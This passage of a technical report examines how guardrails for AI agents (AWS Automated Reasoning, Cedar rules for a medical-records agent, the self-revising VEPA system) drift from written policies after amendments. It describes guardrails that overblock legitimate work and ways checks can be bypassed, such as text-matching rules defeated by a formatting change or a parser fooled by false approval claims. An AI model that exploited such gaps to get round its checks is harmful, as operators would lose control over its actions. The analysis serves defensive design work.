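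The post's example shows that passing tests can miss a serious error. A policy grants parental leave after 6 months, and a test fails because the rule also covers a part-time employee with 8 months of service. The workflow adds a rule that denies leave to part-time employees, but it also deletes the rule that granted leave after 6 months. All four tests pass, and the next step in the walkthrough is to accept the changes. Unless the policy has another rule not shown in the walkthrough, it no longer has any rule that makes an employee eligible, and a correct "yes" to a full-time employee with ten years of service would be judged only satisfiable. A better edit would have kept the original rule and limited it to full-time employees.

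AWS warns in the post that refinement can pull a rule away from the source document, and recommends comparing fidelity reports from before and after the refinement. In the example, the coverage score should fall, because the sentence about 6 months no longer has a rule. AWS's *Use Kiro CLI with an Automated Reasoning policy*, which covers an assistant that edits policies on request, warns that the assistant may fit its changes too closely to one failing test. It also notes that the policy may be right and the test's expected result wrong.

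It is safest to correct the tests before changing the rules. Someone who knows the policy finds the stored tests whose answers the amendment changes and corrects their expected results. The corrected tests fail against the old rules, which gives the workflow the right target. The reviewer can find the affected tests by looking for employees with between 6 and 12 months of service. Putting a date in each question, as OpenFisca's tests do, would also help.

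### Changes that nobody uploads

Someone has to know that the handbook has changed before any of these steps can begin. The service works from uploaded copies, which don't change when HR publishes a new edition, so the old rules, tests and document still agree with one another.

An outdated policy can make a good chatbot worse. Suppose the chatbot has access to the new handbook and correctly tells an employee with 9 months of service that she is eligible. The check finds the answer invalid and returns the 12-month rule as the reason. If the company has set up automatic revision, the chatbot rewrites its answer to fit the repealed rule, and the service approves it. In An and colleagues' trial on business policies, 83% of invalid answers became valid within five rounds of revision. That is a good result if the rules are correct, but with outdated rules it means revision can replace correct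 answers with wrong ones. A company could guard against this by having someone review any sudden rise in "invalid" findings that cite the same rule.

Some amendments affect only the English descriptions of variables. AWS's sample description of `isFullTime` covers people who work 40 or more hours a week. If the company starts to treat 35 hours as full-time, both parental leave rules stay the same, but the description has to change. The solver can't detect an outdated description because it receives only true or false. The fidelity report assesses variables as well as rules, so it might catch the mismatch if it uses the new handbook.

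The second workflow from June 2026 edits these descriptions. It looks for variables that the translating models confuse, such as `tenureMonths` and `monthsOfService`, and proposes merging them or rewriting their descriptions. It needs no source document or tests. The two names will usually mean the same thing, but if the handbook counts continuous service for parental leave and total service for long-service awards, merging them would give some people who left and came back the wrong answer. Whoever approves the merge has to know that the company makes this distinction.

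If the revised handbook adds a condition, such as excluding employees on probation, the rules need a new variable for it. Until someone adds that variable, the service can approve the answer "eligible" for an employee who mentions being on probation, just as it could with the fake doctor's note. It would probably list the mention of probation as untranslated, so a company that regularly reviews untranslated text might discover the omission.

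The simplest precaution would be to run the fidelity report regularly, say monthly, against the current handbook on the company's website. A drop in the accuracy score would then prompt somebody to look, even if HR had forgotten to tell the team that maintains the rules. The report would not catch a decision that HR announced only by email, or a ruling that changed what "continuous service" means.

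The company should also archive each edition of the handbook. A numbered version preserves the rules permanently, but the service keeps source documents with the workflow that used them, and a policy can have only two workflows at a time. To start a third, the customer must delete one, which probably deletes the stored handbook too. An auditor could later establish that version 1 required more than 12 months of service, but would need the company's own copy of the handbook to check whether that was ever company policy.

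## Eighty-eight rules for a medical records agent, encoded by hand and by machine

In 2026 two groups encoded the same written policy, a set of 88 rules for an AI agent that reads and edits patients' medical records. Hong and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote their guardrails by hand. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had language models translate the policy into Cedar. They then ran the Cedar rules on recordings of the Carnegie Mellon agent, and the two encodings often disagreed. After an amendment, an engineer likewise has to work out where the old and new encodings disagree and which one is right.

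### Most benchmarks have no rules to encode

Hong and colleagues began by looking for written rules in 80 benchmarks that test whether agents behave safely and securely. Of these, 61% gave the agent no safety or security requirements, and another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining the terms. Only seven had requirements that someone could check against a record of the agent's actions.

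The researchers considered reconstructing rules for some of the other benchmarks from their test cases, but the cases often conflicted. In a benchmark for sales software, one task expected the agent to refuse, on privacy grounds, to judge whether a sales lead was qualified, while another expected it to answer almost the same question. Such a benchmark also has no source text, so an engineer could not validate any encoding of its rules.

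### The hand-coded checks

The study used three benchmarks: τ²-Bench's airline agent, CAR-bench's in-car voice assistant, and MedAgentBench's medical records agent. Code could enforce 74% of the requirements, including 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for the medical records. For 95% of those, a simple check was enough, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The other five, all medical, needed a guardrail that tracks the order of tool calls or the flow of information.

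The researchers put the checks inside the tools and ran each benchmark with and without them:

| Benchmark and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without guardrails | Tasks completed without guardrails | Tasks completed with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

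With the guardrails on, violations of these rules necessarily fell to zero, because the checks that had counted them now blocked them. Completion rates are more informative, and they rose on all three benchmarks. The gains on τ²-Bench could be due to chance, but those on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench were statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that the guardrails helped because a blocked agent got an error message naming the rule it had broken, so it could correct the call.

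MedAgentBench originally had no safety policy, so the researchers generated one. GPT-5.2 drafted 50 rules. An automated hazard analysis produced 5,138 more candidates, which the researchers cut to 38 by sampling and merging. Of the 88 rules, 31 were out of scope, some because none of the agent's tools could do what the rules described.

The researchers then hand-coded 23 of the 34 enforceable medical rules. The benchmark already enforced one of the others. The remaining ten required medical knowledge that the team lacked. Even a simple check, such as whether a dose is in the right units for the drug, can require a medical expert.

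### Having language models write the rules

Mondl, Maisel and Brock, who work for a company called Sondera, used a loop with these parts:

- **Schema.** A program reads the tool descriptions and lists the tools, their inputs and each input's type.
- **Generator.** Gemini 3 Pro receives the schema, the agent's instructions and the written policy, and writes Cedar rules.
- **Deterministic critic.** Cedar's own software looks for faulty syntax, names that aren't in the schema, rules that can never apply, and conflicts between rules. It returns any errors to the generator, which gets up to three retries.
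- **Model critic.** Gemini 2.5 Flash judges whether the rules match the written policy, and a second call to the same model checks that judgment.

The deterministic critic does verification, and only the model critic attempts validation. So when the paper calls the output "formally verified", it doesn't mean that anyone has proved the rules faithful to the policy.

The Cedar rules are also only partly independent of Hong and colleagues' code. To make the comparison fair, Mondl and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 copy further constraints from that code. Of the 39 prohibitions in the published files, 19 cite the written policy and 20 cite lines of the code.

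Both groups encoded section 3.1 of the policy. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

```
Written policy
    use health information only for patient care

Hand-coded check
    refuse if purpose.lower() is not "patient care"

Cedar rule
    forbid the call if its text
        contains          "purpose":"
        and doesn't contain   "purpose":"patient care"
```

The hand-coded check converts the stated purpose to lower case before comparing it, so an agent that writes "Patient Care" gets through. The Cedar rule searches the text of the whole call for the lower-case phrase and would block that agent. The recorded agents always used lower case, so this difference didn't affect the results, but it could with a different model.

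Mondl and colleagues say their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded ones. They infer this from how often Cedar blocked the agent, without counting the rules covered. Their files list the policy as 56 points, and the Cedar rules that cite the policy draw on 17 of those points. A point can contain several of the 88 rules, so it isn't clear which encoding covers more.

### 85 of 86 runs blocked

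Mondl and colleagues replayed the recorded tool calls through Cedar and counted how many runs it blocked. MedAgentBench has 300 ordinary tasks, and Hong and colleagues had run them with three sets of tools. The last column follows from the others by subtraction:

| Tools | Runs that broke a hand-coded rule | Runs Cedar blocked | Blocked runs among those that tried to write | Blocked runs among the rest |
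|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic web requests | 39% | 91 | 89 of 89 | 2 of 211 |
| Separate tools, no guardrails | 23% | 173 | 79 of 84 | 94 of 216 |
| Separate tools with hand-coded guardrails | 0% | 167 | 85 of 86 | 82 of 214 |

Some of the blocks in the bottom row may be violations of parts of the policy that the hand-coded guardrails missed. The paper treats them all that way, even though Cedar blocked 99% of the ordinary runs that tried to change a record. It also blocked all 32 such runs on a separate set of tasks designed to trick the agent into breaking the policy, again with the hand-coded guardrails in place, so it barely distinguishes writes in adversarial runs from those in ordinary ones.

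Mondl and colleagues measured coverage but not whether the agent could still do its job. Hong and colleagues' completion rate allows a rough estimate. With the hand-coded guardrails, the agent completed 67% of the ordinary tasks, or about 200. Cedar left only 133 of the ordinary-task runs unblocked. Even if all 133 succeeded, Cedar blocked at least 67 runs in which the agent had finished its task without breaking any of the 23 hand-coded rules. If every block had ended the run, the agent could have completed at most 44% of the tasks.

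A live agent might do better than a recorded one, because it would see the denial and could adjust. A completed task also doesn't prove that a block was wrong, since an agent can enter the right prescription but violate the policy by not asking the doctor to confirm it. Judging the blocks requires looking at the rules behind them.

### The rules that did the blocking

Mondl and colleagues published the number of times each rule fired, without separating the sets of tools. One call can set off several rules. These six were among the most active:

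| Rule | Source | Times fired |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the patient's identity before a write | Policy, section 2.4 | 416 |
| Get the user's confirmation before a write | Policy, section 5.1 | 416 |
| Stop after a tool error | Policy, section 6.3 | 346 |
| Service requests must have priority "stat" | Hand-coded guardrails | 280 |
| Don't repeat a failed write | Policy, section 6.4 | 173 |
| Fetch no more than 50 records at a time | Policy, section 3.4 | 139 |

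The top two rules fired equally often because they depend on the same yes-or-no value, `pending_write_confirmed`. Cedar evaluates one request at a time without access to earlier messages, so a separate program sets this value. The program sets it to true when the agent has restated the patient's record number and date of birth and the user has confirmed in their latest message. But Section 5.1 requires confirmation of the exact content of the write, which the program doesn't check.

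Without the hand-coded guardrails, the agent may often have written to records without asking, in which case Cedar was right to block it. The blocks are more suspicious when the guardrails are present. According to comments in the Cedar files, the Carnegie Mellon tools had their own confirmation step, in which the user replied "CONFIRM". The program that sets `pending_write_confirmed` may have failed to recognise that reply. Reading a sample of the 85 blocked runs would probably show whether Cedar was right to block them, but Mondl and colleagues don't report doing this.

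The rule about tool errors probably blocks legitimate work. The written policy requires the agent to stop after an error, report the failure and propose safe next steps. The Cedar rule forbids any tool call while the last tool result is an error. But the hand-coded guardrails reject a bad call by returning an error, and Hong and colleagues attribute the improvement in completed tasks to the agent's corrected second attempt, which the Cedar rule would block. In live use, the agent could get stuck if only a successful call resets the error, because the rule would forbid every call.

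Section 6.4 allows an agent to repeat a failed write if it can confirm that the first attempt had no effect, but the encoding leaves out this exception. A write that a guardrail refused never reached the patient's record, so repeating it should be fine, but Cedar forbids it.

The "stat" rule conflicts with section 5.5 of the written policy, which says an agent may mark a request "stat" (to be carried out immediately) only if the user asked for urgency. The hand-coded guardrails required "stat" on every service request, apparently to match the benchmark's data, and Claude copied the requirement. If a doctor asks for a routine referral, Cedar blocks the request whether the agent marks it "routine" or "stat". Only a request with no priority satisfies both rules.

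The deterministic critic looks for conflicts but would have trouble finding this one. For each write, the guardrail sends Cedar two requests, one with the inputs as a single piece of text and one with selected inputs as separate fields. Section 5.5 applies to the first request and the stat rule to the second, so no single request falls under both. Even if both rules applied to the same request, the rule set would be logically consistent, because it still allows urgent orders. Only someone who knows that hospitals place routine orders would see the problem. Bench-Capon and Coenen called this soft inconsistency.

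The limit of 50 records comes from an instruction to retrieve only what is needed. Neither the written policy nor the hand-coded guardrails contain a number. A doctor who wants two years of a patient's blood sugar readings could easily need more than 50.

The encoding can also be too lax. Section 5.12 requires the user to confirm an allergy review before the agent orders medication. The program that checks for this confirmation searches the user's messages for terms such as "reviewed", "verified" or "none". A doctor who answers "none" to an unrelated question might therefore pass the check.

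### Comparing two versions by their decisions

Suppose the hospital replaces the vague instruction in section 3.4 with two limits. The agent may fetch up to 100 observations (lab results and vital signs) at a time, and up to 20 of any other kind of record.

An engineer first has to find the affected rule. Every Cedar rule in Mondl and colleagues' files has a source annotation, such as `policy.md§3.4`, so a text search will find it. This is a simple form of structural correspondence, but the annotation records only a section number, not the wording or the edition. If the hospital renumbers its policy, the annotations will point to the wrong sections. The rules copied from the hand-coded guardrails cite line numbers in a program, which become wrong when somebody inserts a line above them.

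The engineer then rewrites the rule:

```
Old version
    forbid get_observation, get_condition,
           get_medication_request and get_procedure
        when count > 50

New version
    forbid get_observation
        when count > 100
    forbid get_condition and get_medication_request
        when count > 20
```

The engineer has forgotten `get_procedure`. Cedar's validator accepts the new version because every name is in the schema and every type is right. A line-by-line comparison of the two files would show the edit, but a reviewer could overlook the missing tool.

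Cedar also lets its users compare what two versions do. A compiler turns each version into a logical formula, so that an SMT solver can search for a request on which they differ (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024, *Cedar*). O(r) means that the old version allows a request r, and N(r) means that the new version allows it. The solver looks for a request that satisfies N(r) ∧ ¬O(r), which only the new version allows, and for one that satisfies O(r) ∧ ¬N(r), which only the old version allows.

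AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* uses four labels for the results. The versions are equivalent if the solver finds neither kind of request. The new version is more permissive if the solver finds only the first kind, and less permissive if it finds only the second. If it finds both, the versions are incomparable. For the hospital's amendment, the comparison would give:

| Tool | Result | Example request |
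|---|---|---|
| `get_observation` | More permissive | 75 records: denied before, allowed now |
| `get_condition` | Less permissive | 30 records: allowed before, denied now |
| `get_medication_request` | Less permissive | 30 records: allowed before, denied now |
| `get_procedure` | More permissive | 500 records: denied before, allowed now |

For `get_observation`, the first search looks for a count above 50 and at most 100, such as 75. The second looks for a count that is both at most 50 and above 100, which is impossible.

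The last row shows the mistake, since the amendment was supposed to tighten the limit on procedures. A reviewer who can't read Cedar could still catch it by writing down the expected label for each tool before running the comparison. This also helps when an edit has a counterintuitive effect. In AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a shop gives discounts on bulk orders unless they include limited-edition products. Someone adds a condition to the exclusion, so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 items. The rule looks stricter, but an order of 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount.

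The comparison is fast and reliable. In Cutler and colleagues' tests, Cedar took an average of 75 milliseconds to encode and solve a question about a set of rules. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) proved five such analyses correct, and a tool built on them found possible mistakes in three of eight example applications. Cedar's command-line tool prints only one example request for each comparison. To find out which real work an amendment affects, the hospital could also run both versions of the rules over last month's log.

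Comparing the old and new versions can't establish that the new one is right. If the engineer wrote `count >= 20` by mistake, the agent could fetch at most 19 diagnoses, but the label for `get_condition` would still be "less permissive", as expected. A second person or model could encode the amendment separately, and the solver could compare the two new versions. It would then return a request for exactly 20 records as a case where they differ. The same method would have found the disagreement over 65-year-olds in the food assistance rules, though it wouldn't have shown which reading was correct.

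The solver also checks only the Cedar rules. If an engineer changes the program that sets `pending_write_confirmed`, the guardrail may make different decisions about every write, yet the solver will still find the rules equivalent. Amazon has since released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier tool calls. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Cedar's solver-based analysis doesn't support such conditions. The two most active rules in the medical encoding depend on the order of events, so for now an engineer would have to rely on tests for them.

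Cedar's tool can run stored tests that list the expected decision and the rules that should have caused it. Naming the rules matters when an encoding blocks too much, because a test that checks only whether an order without an allergy review is denied would pass even if the allergy rule were broken, as long as the confirmation rule blocked the order.

The hospital could also try the rules without enforcing them. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes a log-only mode that records what a rule would have decided. A clinician could review a sample of the logged denials to estimate how many were mistakes before any of them could delay a patient's treatment.

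### When the tools change but the policy doesn't

Changes like the renamed `amount` in the shop's refund tool are called schema drift. Suppose the hospital's software supplier renames `post_medication_request` to `create_medication_order`. The policy is the same, so nobody thinks to review the rules.

The hand-coded checks are inside the tool, so they still run under the new name. But they require the hospital to control the tool's code. Hong and colleagues also had to add inputs to six of the eight medical tools to give the checks the facts they needed. If the supplier ships a replacement tool, the hospital has to add the checks and inputs again.

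In the Cedar encoding, the effect of the new name depends on how each rule refers to the tool. Some rules name it as an action in the schema. When the program generates a new schema, the old action disappears and the validator reports an error. Other rules, including those on confirmation and allergies, compare the tool's name with text. These rules no longer match medication orders, but the validator reports no error because any text is valid there. The encoding begins with a rule that permits everything not forbidden, so the orders go through without confirmation.

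Other changes have different effects:

| Change | Hand-coded checks | Cedar rules |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed tool | Still apply | Some cause a validation error, others silently stop applying |
| Renamed input | Need editing, and the call probably fails until then | May silently stop applying |
| Space added after each colon in the text of a call | No effect | Some stop applying, others block everything |
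| New tool that writes to records | None until someone adds them | Mostly none, so the writes usually go through |

The validator can miss a renamed input even when the schema is up to date. The rule that limits record counts first checks whether the call has an input called `_count`. If only `get_observation` renames that input, the rule stops limiting observations but still works for the other three tools. Cutler and colleagues' validator warns about rules that can never apply, but this one still can. Comparing versions would not help either, because the Cedar tool checks both versions against a single schema.

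The added space has opposite effects on two rules. The rule on patient care looks for `"purpose":"` without a space, so it no longer finds a match and lets an agent retrieve records for marketing. Another rule blocks any write that lacks a patient reference in one exact format. With the added space, it never finds that format, so it blocks every write. Doctors would soon report the blocked writes, but probably not the marketing query.

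The replayed runs suggest that tool names already affected the results. With the same tasks and policy, among runs that never tried to write, Cedar blocked 2 of 211 when the agent had generic web requests and 94 of 216 when it had separate tools. The limit on record counts refers to the separate tools by name, so it probably couldn't apply to a generic request. The naming difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the agents may also have behaved differently.

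Amazon's own product avoids some of these problems. AWS's *Schema constraints* explains that the service generates the schema from the current tool descriptions and gives each tool its own action and typed inputs, so rules don't need to search through text. The service also denies any call that no rule permits. If each permission names a specific tool, a new or renamed tool stays blocked until someone writes a rule permitting it.

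AWS also describes a build pipeline that validates Cedar rules and reruns their tests whenever someone edits the rules. To catch schema drift, the hospital would also need to run the pipeline after every tool update, using new test cases. The stored cases contain the old tool names and formats, so the old rules would still pass those tests.

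## VEPA, a guardrail that revises its own rules

So far, every encoding has started from a written text, and somebody had to notice when the text changed. A guardrail could instead learn its rules from people's verdicts on its past decisions. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, October 2026), by researchers at Google and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, describes a guardrail that works this way. It starts with no rules, and after each batch of agent actions it receives labels showing which decisions were right. A language model then proposes changes to its rules.

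VEPA revises its rules to handle risks that nobody foresaw when the agent was deployed, such as a new kind of attack. An amended policy is a different problem because it changes the right answer in some cases.

### Events, rules and conflicts

A language model first turns each agent action into a typed event, a record with eight fields: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorization, context and tool. Each field takes a value from a fixed list, or "unknown" if the value isn't clear from the conversation.

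A rule pairs a condition with a decision, either allow or refuse. The condition is a list of tests that must all hold. Each test checks either that a field's value is in a given set or that it is not. If no rule matches an event, the guardrail abstains.

With some invented field names, two rules for the shop's refunds might look like this:

```
Rule A: refuse if
    action.type       in {refund}
    action.amount     in {over_50}
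    authorization     in {none, unknown}

Rule B: allow if
    action.type       in {refund}
    context.product   in {recalled}
```

Two rules r and r′ conflict if their decisions d differ and at least one possible event satisfies both conditions. If Scope(r) is the set of events that satisfy r's condition, this means:

d(r) ≠ d(r′) and Scope(r) ∩ Scope(r′) ≠ ∅

An unapproved $80 refund on a recalled kettle satisfies both rule A and rule B, so they conflict. The checker finds the overlap by comparing the fields the rules share. They share only `action.type`, and both accept `refund` there. Adding `context.product not_in {recalled}` to rule A would remove the overlap.

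Cedar would resolve the same conflict by applying the prohibition. VEPA's checker instead rejects the whole proposed rule set and returns the kettle case to the language model as a counterexample. Because every field has a finite list of values, the checker can find every conflict, while British Coal's tools could find only some contradictions. The checker also rejects rules that conflict only in situations that might never arise.

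The test `recipient not_in {external}` is true when the recipient is unknown, so a rule that uses it to allow emails would let the agent write to someone it couldn't identify. Prolog's negation as failure caused a similar problem. To prevent this in VEPA, the rule has to list "unknown" among the excluded values, and the instructions to the language model explain this.

The guarantees apply only after a model has parsed the event. The same typed event and the same active rules always produce the same decision, but the parsing model can misread a conversation, or an attacker can fool it. A customer who falsely claims to have approval could therefore get past rule A. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that trusted software could fill in more of the event's fields.

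### How the rules change

At each update, the system sorts its labelled events into two archives, one for events that the current rules decided correctly and one for those they got wrong or left undecided. The language model sees examples from both and proposes a patch, which can combine five kinds of edit:

- **Add** a rule for cases that no rule covers.
- **Delete** a rule that causes errors or duplicates others.
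- **Rewrite** a rule's condition to make it broader or narrower.
- **Split** a broad rule into narrower ones.
- **Merge** rules that have the same decision.

The checker discards any patch that uses an undeclared field or value, or that creates a conflict. The system then scores each remaining patch on how well it repairs past failures and avoids regressions, which are events that the old rules decide correctly but the new rules don't. For example, a patch that refuses every refund over $50 would stop the unapproved ones, but it would cause regressions by wrongly refusing refunds that a supervisor had approved.

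The system tries up to 30 patches per update. It drops a patch if another patch beats it on one of the two scores and at least equals it on the other. From the rest, it picks the patch whose lower score is highest.

### When a rule takes effect

A rule that passes the checker has no power over the agent until it has a good enough record. Every labelled event that satisfies the rule's condition counts as a support if the label agrees with the rule's decision, and as a contradiction if it doesn't. Let q be the probability that the rule is wrong about an event it covers. After s supports and c contradictions, the estimate of q is:

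q ~ Beta(a₀ + c, b₀ + s)

The Beta distribution describes how plausible each error rate between 0 and 1 is. It narrows as evidence builds up, and a₀ and b₀ represent the assumption before there is any evidence. The rule is active only while

Q₁₋δ [Beta(a₀ + c, b₀ + s)] ≤ τ

where Q₁₋δ is the error rate that q stays below with probability 1 − δ, and τ is the highest value the operator will accept.

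Nguyen and colleagues set a₀ and b₀ to 1, which makes every error rate equally plausible at the start, and τ to 0.05. They set δ to 0.5, so the quantile is the median, and being active means only that a rule's error rate is more likely than not to be below 5%. At these settings, a rule needs 13 supports to be active if it has no contradictions, about 32 if it has one, and about 51 if it has two.

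VEPA uses the median so that rules take effect sooner when labels are scarce. Requiring 95% confidence instead would raise the number of supports needed by a rule with no contradictions from 13 to 58. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) shows the risk of leaving no margin. In its experiments with models that return a confidence with each answer, thresholds that only just met a demanding accuracy target on a sample missed it on the full set of cases in 39% to 53% of trials.

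*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) had earlier applied a similar gate to lessons written in English, but a language model then had to interpret them. VEPA runs each rule over the stored events, so it can count its evidence exactly. When the language model rewrites a rule, VEPA scores the new version against every stored label in its scope, however old, instead of reusing the old version's counts.

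### Results on three benchmarks

The researchers replayed recorded agent runs from three benchmarks in batches. After each batch they revealed the labels for a random half of the cases. They repeated this with five random orderings, or seeds, and measured F1, which combines the share of a guardrail's refusals that were right with the share of unsafe cases it refused. The figures average this with the same measure for allowed cases:

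| Benchmark | Cases | F1 where an active rule applied | Lead over the best rival | Cases covered by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSEBench-Safety | 1,476 | 0.81 | 0.02 | about 80% |
| ASSEBench-Security | 817 | Highest of the methods tested | Not stated | about 89% |
| ATBench | 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.09 | about 88% |

The rivals included LiSA, another guardrail that stores its lessons as text, and two older algorithms that learn rules from examples.

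VEPA's ATBench score is good for a small parsing model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but a stronger model can match it without any feedback. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports precision and recall for Gemini 3 Flash that work out to an F1 of about 0.76 on the whole benchmark. VEPA's advantage is therefore mainly that its decisions are repeatable and people can inspect its rules.

Judging by the scores, the gate also seems to overestimate how reliable the rules are. If active rules were wrong less than 5% of the time, F1 should be around 0.95. One likely reason, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the system scores a new rule partly on the same events that led the language model to propose it. They say a stricter version could count only feedback that arrives after the rule exists.

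On a stream that combined the three benchmarks, VEPA reached 0.86 and LiSA 0.80. Among the cases that every method had previously got right, VEPA made new mistakes on 3.8% and LiSA on 8.5%. In a separate test that counted every abstention as an error, removing the checker lowered F1 by 0.13, and removing the evidence gate lowered it by 0.03.

When the researchers flipped 10% of the revealed labels at random, VEPA scored 0.81 and its closest text-based baseline scored 0.77. That comparison covers only cases where an active rule applied, and the researchers don't report how many there were. The flipped labels would contradict even a perfect rule at twice the rate the gate tolerates, so VEPA may have deactivated many good rules and abstained more often.

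### No experiment reverses a correct answer

Researchers who study changing data distinguish two kinds of drift. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines virtual drift as a change in the mix of inputs. Real drift, which an amendment causes, is a change in the correct answer for the same input, and detecting it usually requires labels.

Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA in many other ways, mostly in the appendices. They extended the stream to 20 and then 30 batches, cut the feedback to 5% of cases, swapped the language models, and corrupted labels specifically on prompt-injection cases. The correct answer does not reverse in any of these experiments. The corrupted labels come closest, because some of them contradict what the system learned earlier, but the system should ignore those. After an amendment, it should learn from contradictory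 labels immediately, even though the first few look the same as corrupted ones.

*Context2Agent Bench* does test cases where a rule change reverses the correct answer. After each policy update, it updates the answers to old customer-service tickets to match the new rules. It then scores three groups of tickets separately: those whose rule changed, those whose rule stayed the same, and those that fall under a new rule. VEPA has no step for updating old answers, so they stay in its archives.

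### An amended refund limit

Suppose the shop's event format sorts refunds into bands, and VEPA has learned to allow unapproved refunds of $30 to $50. From 1 March, these refunds need approval. The correct label for each unapproved one is now "refuse", which contradicts the rule. The table is an illustration that uses the published default settings and assumes that every new label is right and that the old rule had no earlier contradictions:

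| Supports before the amendment | Contradictions that deactivate the old rule | Supports the reversed rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | about 770 |
| 400 | 21 | about 7,600 |

For the rule with 400 supports, the estimated error rate is 4.9% after 20 contradictions and 5.1% after 21. The better a rule's record, the longer it stays active after the policy behind it is repealed. If half the refunds receive feedback, 21 contradictions take about 42 refunds to accumulate, and the rule then stays active until the next update.

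The language model might remove the old rule sooner, but its instructions are to preserve the expected decision of every example that the current rules get right, including February's $40 refunds. A $40 refund in March produces an identical typed event with the opposite label, so no rule can get both right. For such cases, the instructions call for the best patch the model can propose and an explanation of what the fields fail to capture. A person who read that explanation might realise that the missing field is the date.

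If the system adopts the reversed rule, the 400 old refunds no longer match the current rules, so they count as failures under the archives' definition. In the next update, the model is prompted to repair them, and the easiest repair is to restore the repealed rule. Outdated tests can cause the same mistake in Amazon's refinement workflow, but there a person reviews the proposed changes.

The reversed rule also has trouble passing the gate. The system scores it against all the stored labels, so the 400 that supported the old rule now contradict the new one. To pass, the new rule needs roughly 7,600 supporting labels, more than twice the number of cases in all three benchmarks combined. Until then, no active rule covers these refunds. In the paper's tests, a language model decided such cases with the formal rules as context. In the shop, that model would also lack the new policy unless someone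 supplied it.

A coarser event format would hide the problem. Suppose a single band covers all refunds up to $50, and 4% of the refunds in it are above $30. Only those refunds contradict the rule, so its estimated error rate will usually stay below 5%, and the rule will keep allowing them. VEPA can't learn the new limit until an engineer adds a band, because its rules can use only the values in its fixed lists.

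### Letting old evidence fade

Some systems give old evidence less weight. The method in *ReSkill* (2026), designed for agents that learn reusable skills, shrinks the accumulated counts before adding new results, so that outdated evidence doesn't dominate the estimate. If VEPA had shrunk the 400 supports to 40, two contradictions would have been enough to deactivate the rule. But discounting old evidence also weakens rules that are still right. A rule against a rare attack could lose its authority because nobody had tried that attack for a while.

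*PRECEPT* (Shahmansoori, 2026) goes further and discards a learned rule after two failures in a row, whatever its earlier record. This would react quickly to the new refund limit, but it would be a poor choice if labels are unreliable. With one label in ten wrong, a correct rule would get two wrong labels in a row, and so be discarded, about once every 110 labels.

These methods all have to infer the change from the labels, although the shop already knows what changed and when. If someone deleted or corrected the archived labels for refunds of $30 to $50, the reversed rule would need only 13 supports. Alternatively, an engineer could add a field for the policy version. A rule restricted to the new version would ignore the old labels, and the old rule could still explain February's decisions. Both fixes require a person to read the amendment and work out which cases it affects, as they would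 for a hand-written encoding.

### Feedback and the written policy

Waiting for even 13 labels can take too long, because the shop must follow the new limit from 1 March, before anyone has judged a refund under it. VEPA's rules gain authority by agreeing with past labels, whereas a written policy's authority comes from who issued it. VEPA doesn't take the policy as input, so its rules have no links to policy sections that an engineer could follow after an amendment.

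The labels therefore determine what VEPA treats as correct. In the experiments, they came from the benchmarks. For ASSEBench, *AgentAuditor* (2025) describes how five specialists judged whether each recorded run was safe. They judged some ambiguous cases again under a strict and a lenient standard to make two further versions of the benchmark. ATBench consists of synthetic runs, and five reviewers checked its labels. Both groups judged safety in general rather than applying one organisation's written policy.

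Nguyen and colleagues don't specify who would supply the labels in a real deployment. LiSA relies on users to report mistakes, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations can't fully capture changing organisational norms. If the labels came from user reports, an amendment that tightens the rules would produce hardly any contradictions, because customers rarely complain about refunds they should not have received.

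*PolicyBank* (2026) describes a system that uses corrections from a trusted developer or quality engineer to improve an agent's understanding of a written policy. These corrections are a better source of labels, provided the person making them has read the amendment. A supervisor who still thinks the limit is $50 would mark decisions that follow the old rule as correct, and VEPA would count those labels as further support for that rule.

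Such a gap can arise even with a written policy. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial services deployment in which a compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores. The new document was waiting for a person to approve it, so the agent kept applying the old version and checking customers unnecessarily. Internal audit found the problem, which operational monitoring had missed. The paper recommends sending affected cases to a person until the new version is ready.

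VEPA's ability to abstain would suit that approach. On 1 March, the shop could suspend the rules that the amendment affects and send the refunds they cover to a supervisor. An engineer could then encode the new limit from the policy and activate it as soon as someone responsible approves it. The evidence gate would apply only to rules learned for risks that the policy doesn't mention.

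## Guardrails that read the written policy without encoding it

Unlike VEPA, which never receives the written policy, the opposite approach gives the policy to a model every time it makes a decision. If the shop changes "refunds above $50 need approval" to "refunds above $30 need approval", somebody saves the new document and the model applies it to the next refund. No encoding can fall behind the text, because nobody has to write one.

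This would handle most of the changes that caused the shop's encoded rule to fail. When head office decides that store credit counts as a refund, the manager adds a sentence to the policy, and the model can apply it to `issue_credit` even though nobody wrote a rule for that tool. The recall memo can be included as written. If a field is renamed from `amount` to `refund_total`, the model can still treat it as an amount. Nobody has to replace open-textured terms, such as the airline's "explicitly asks", with a formula. The person who wrote the policy can also maintain it without knowing Cedar or Lean.

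### Two models that take a policy as input

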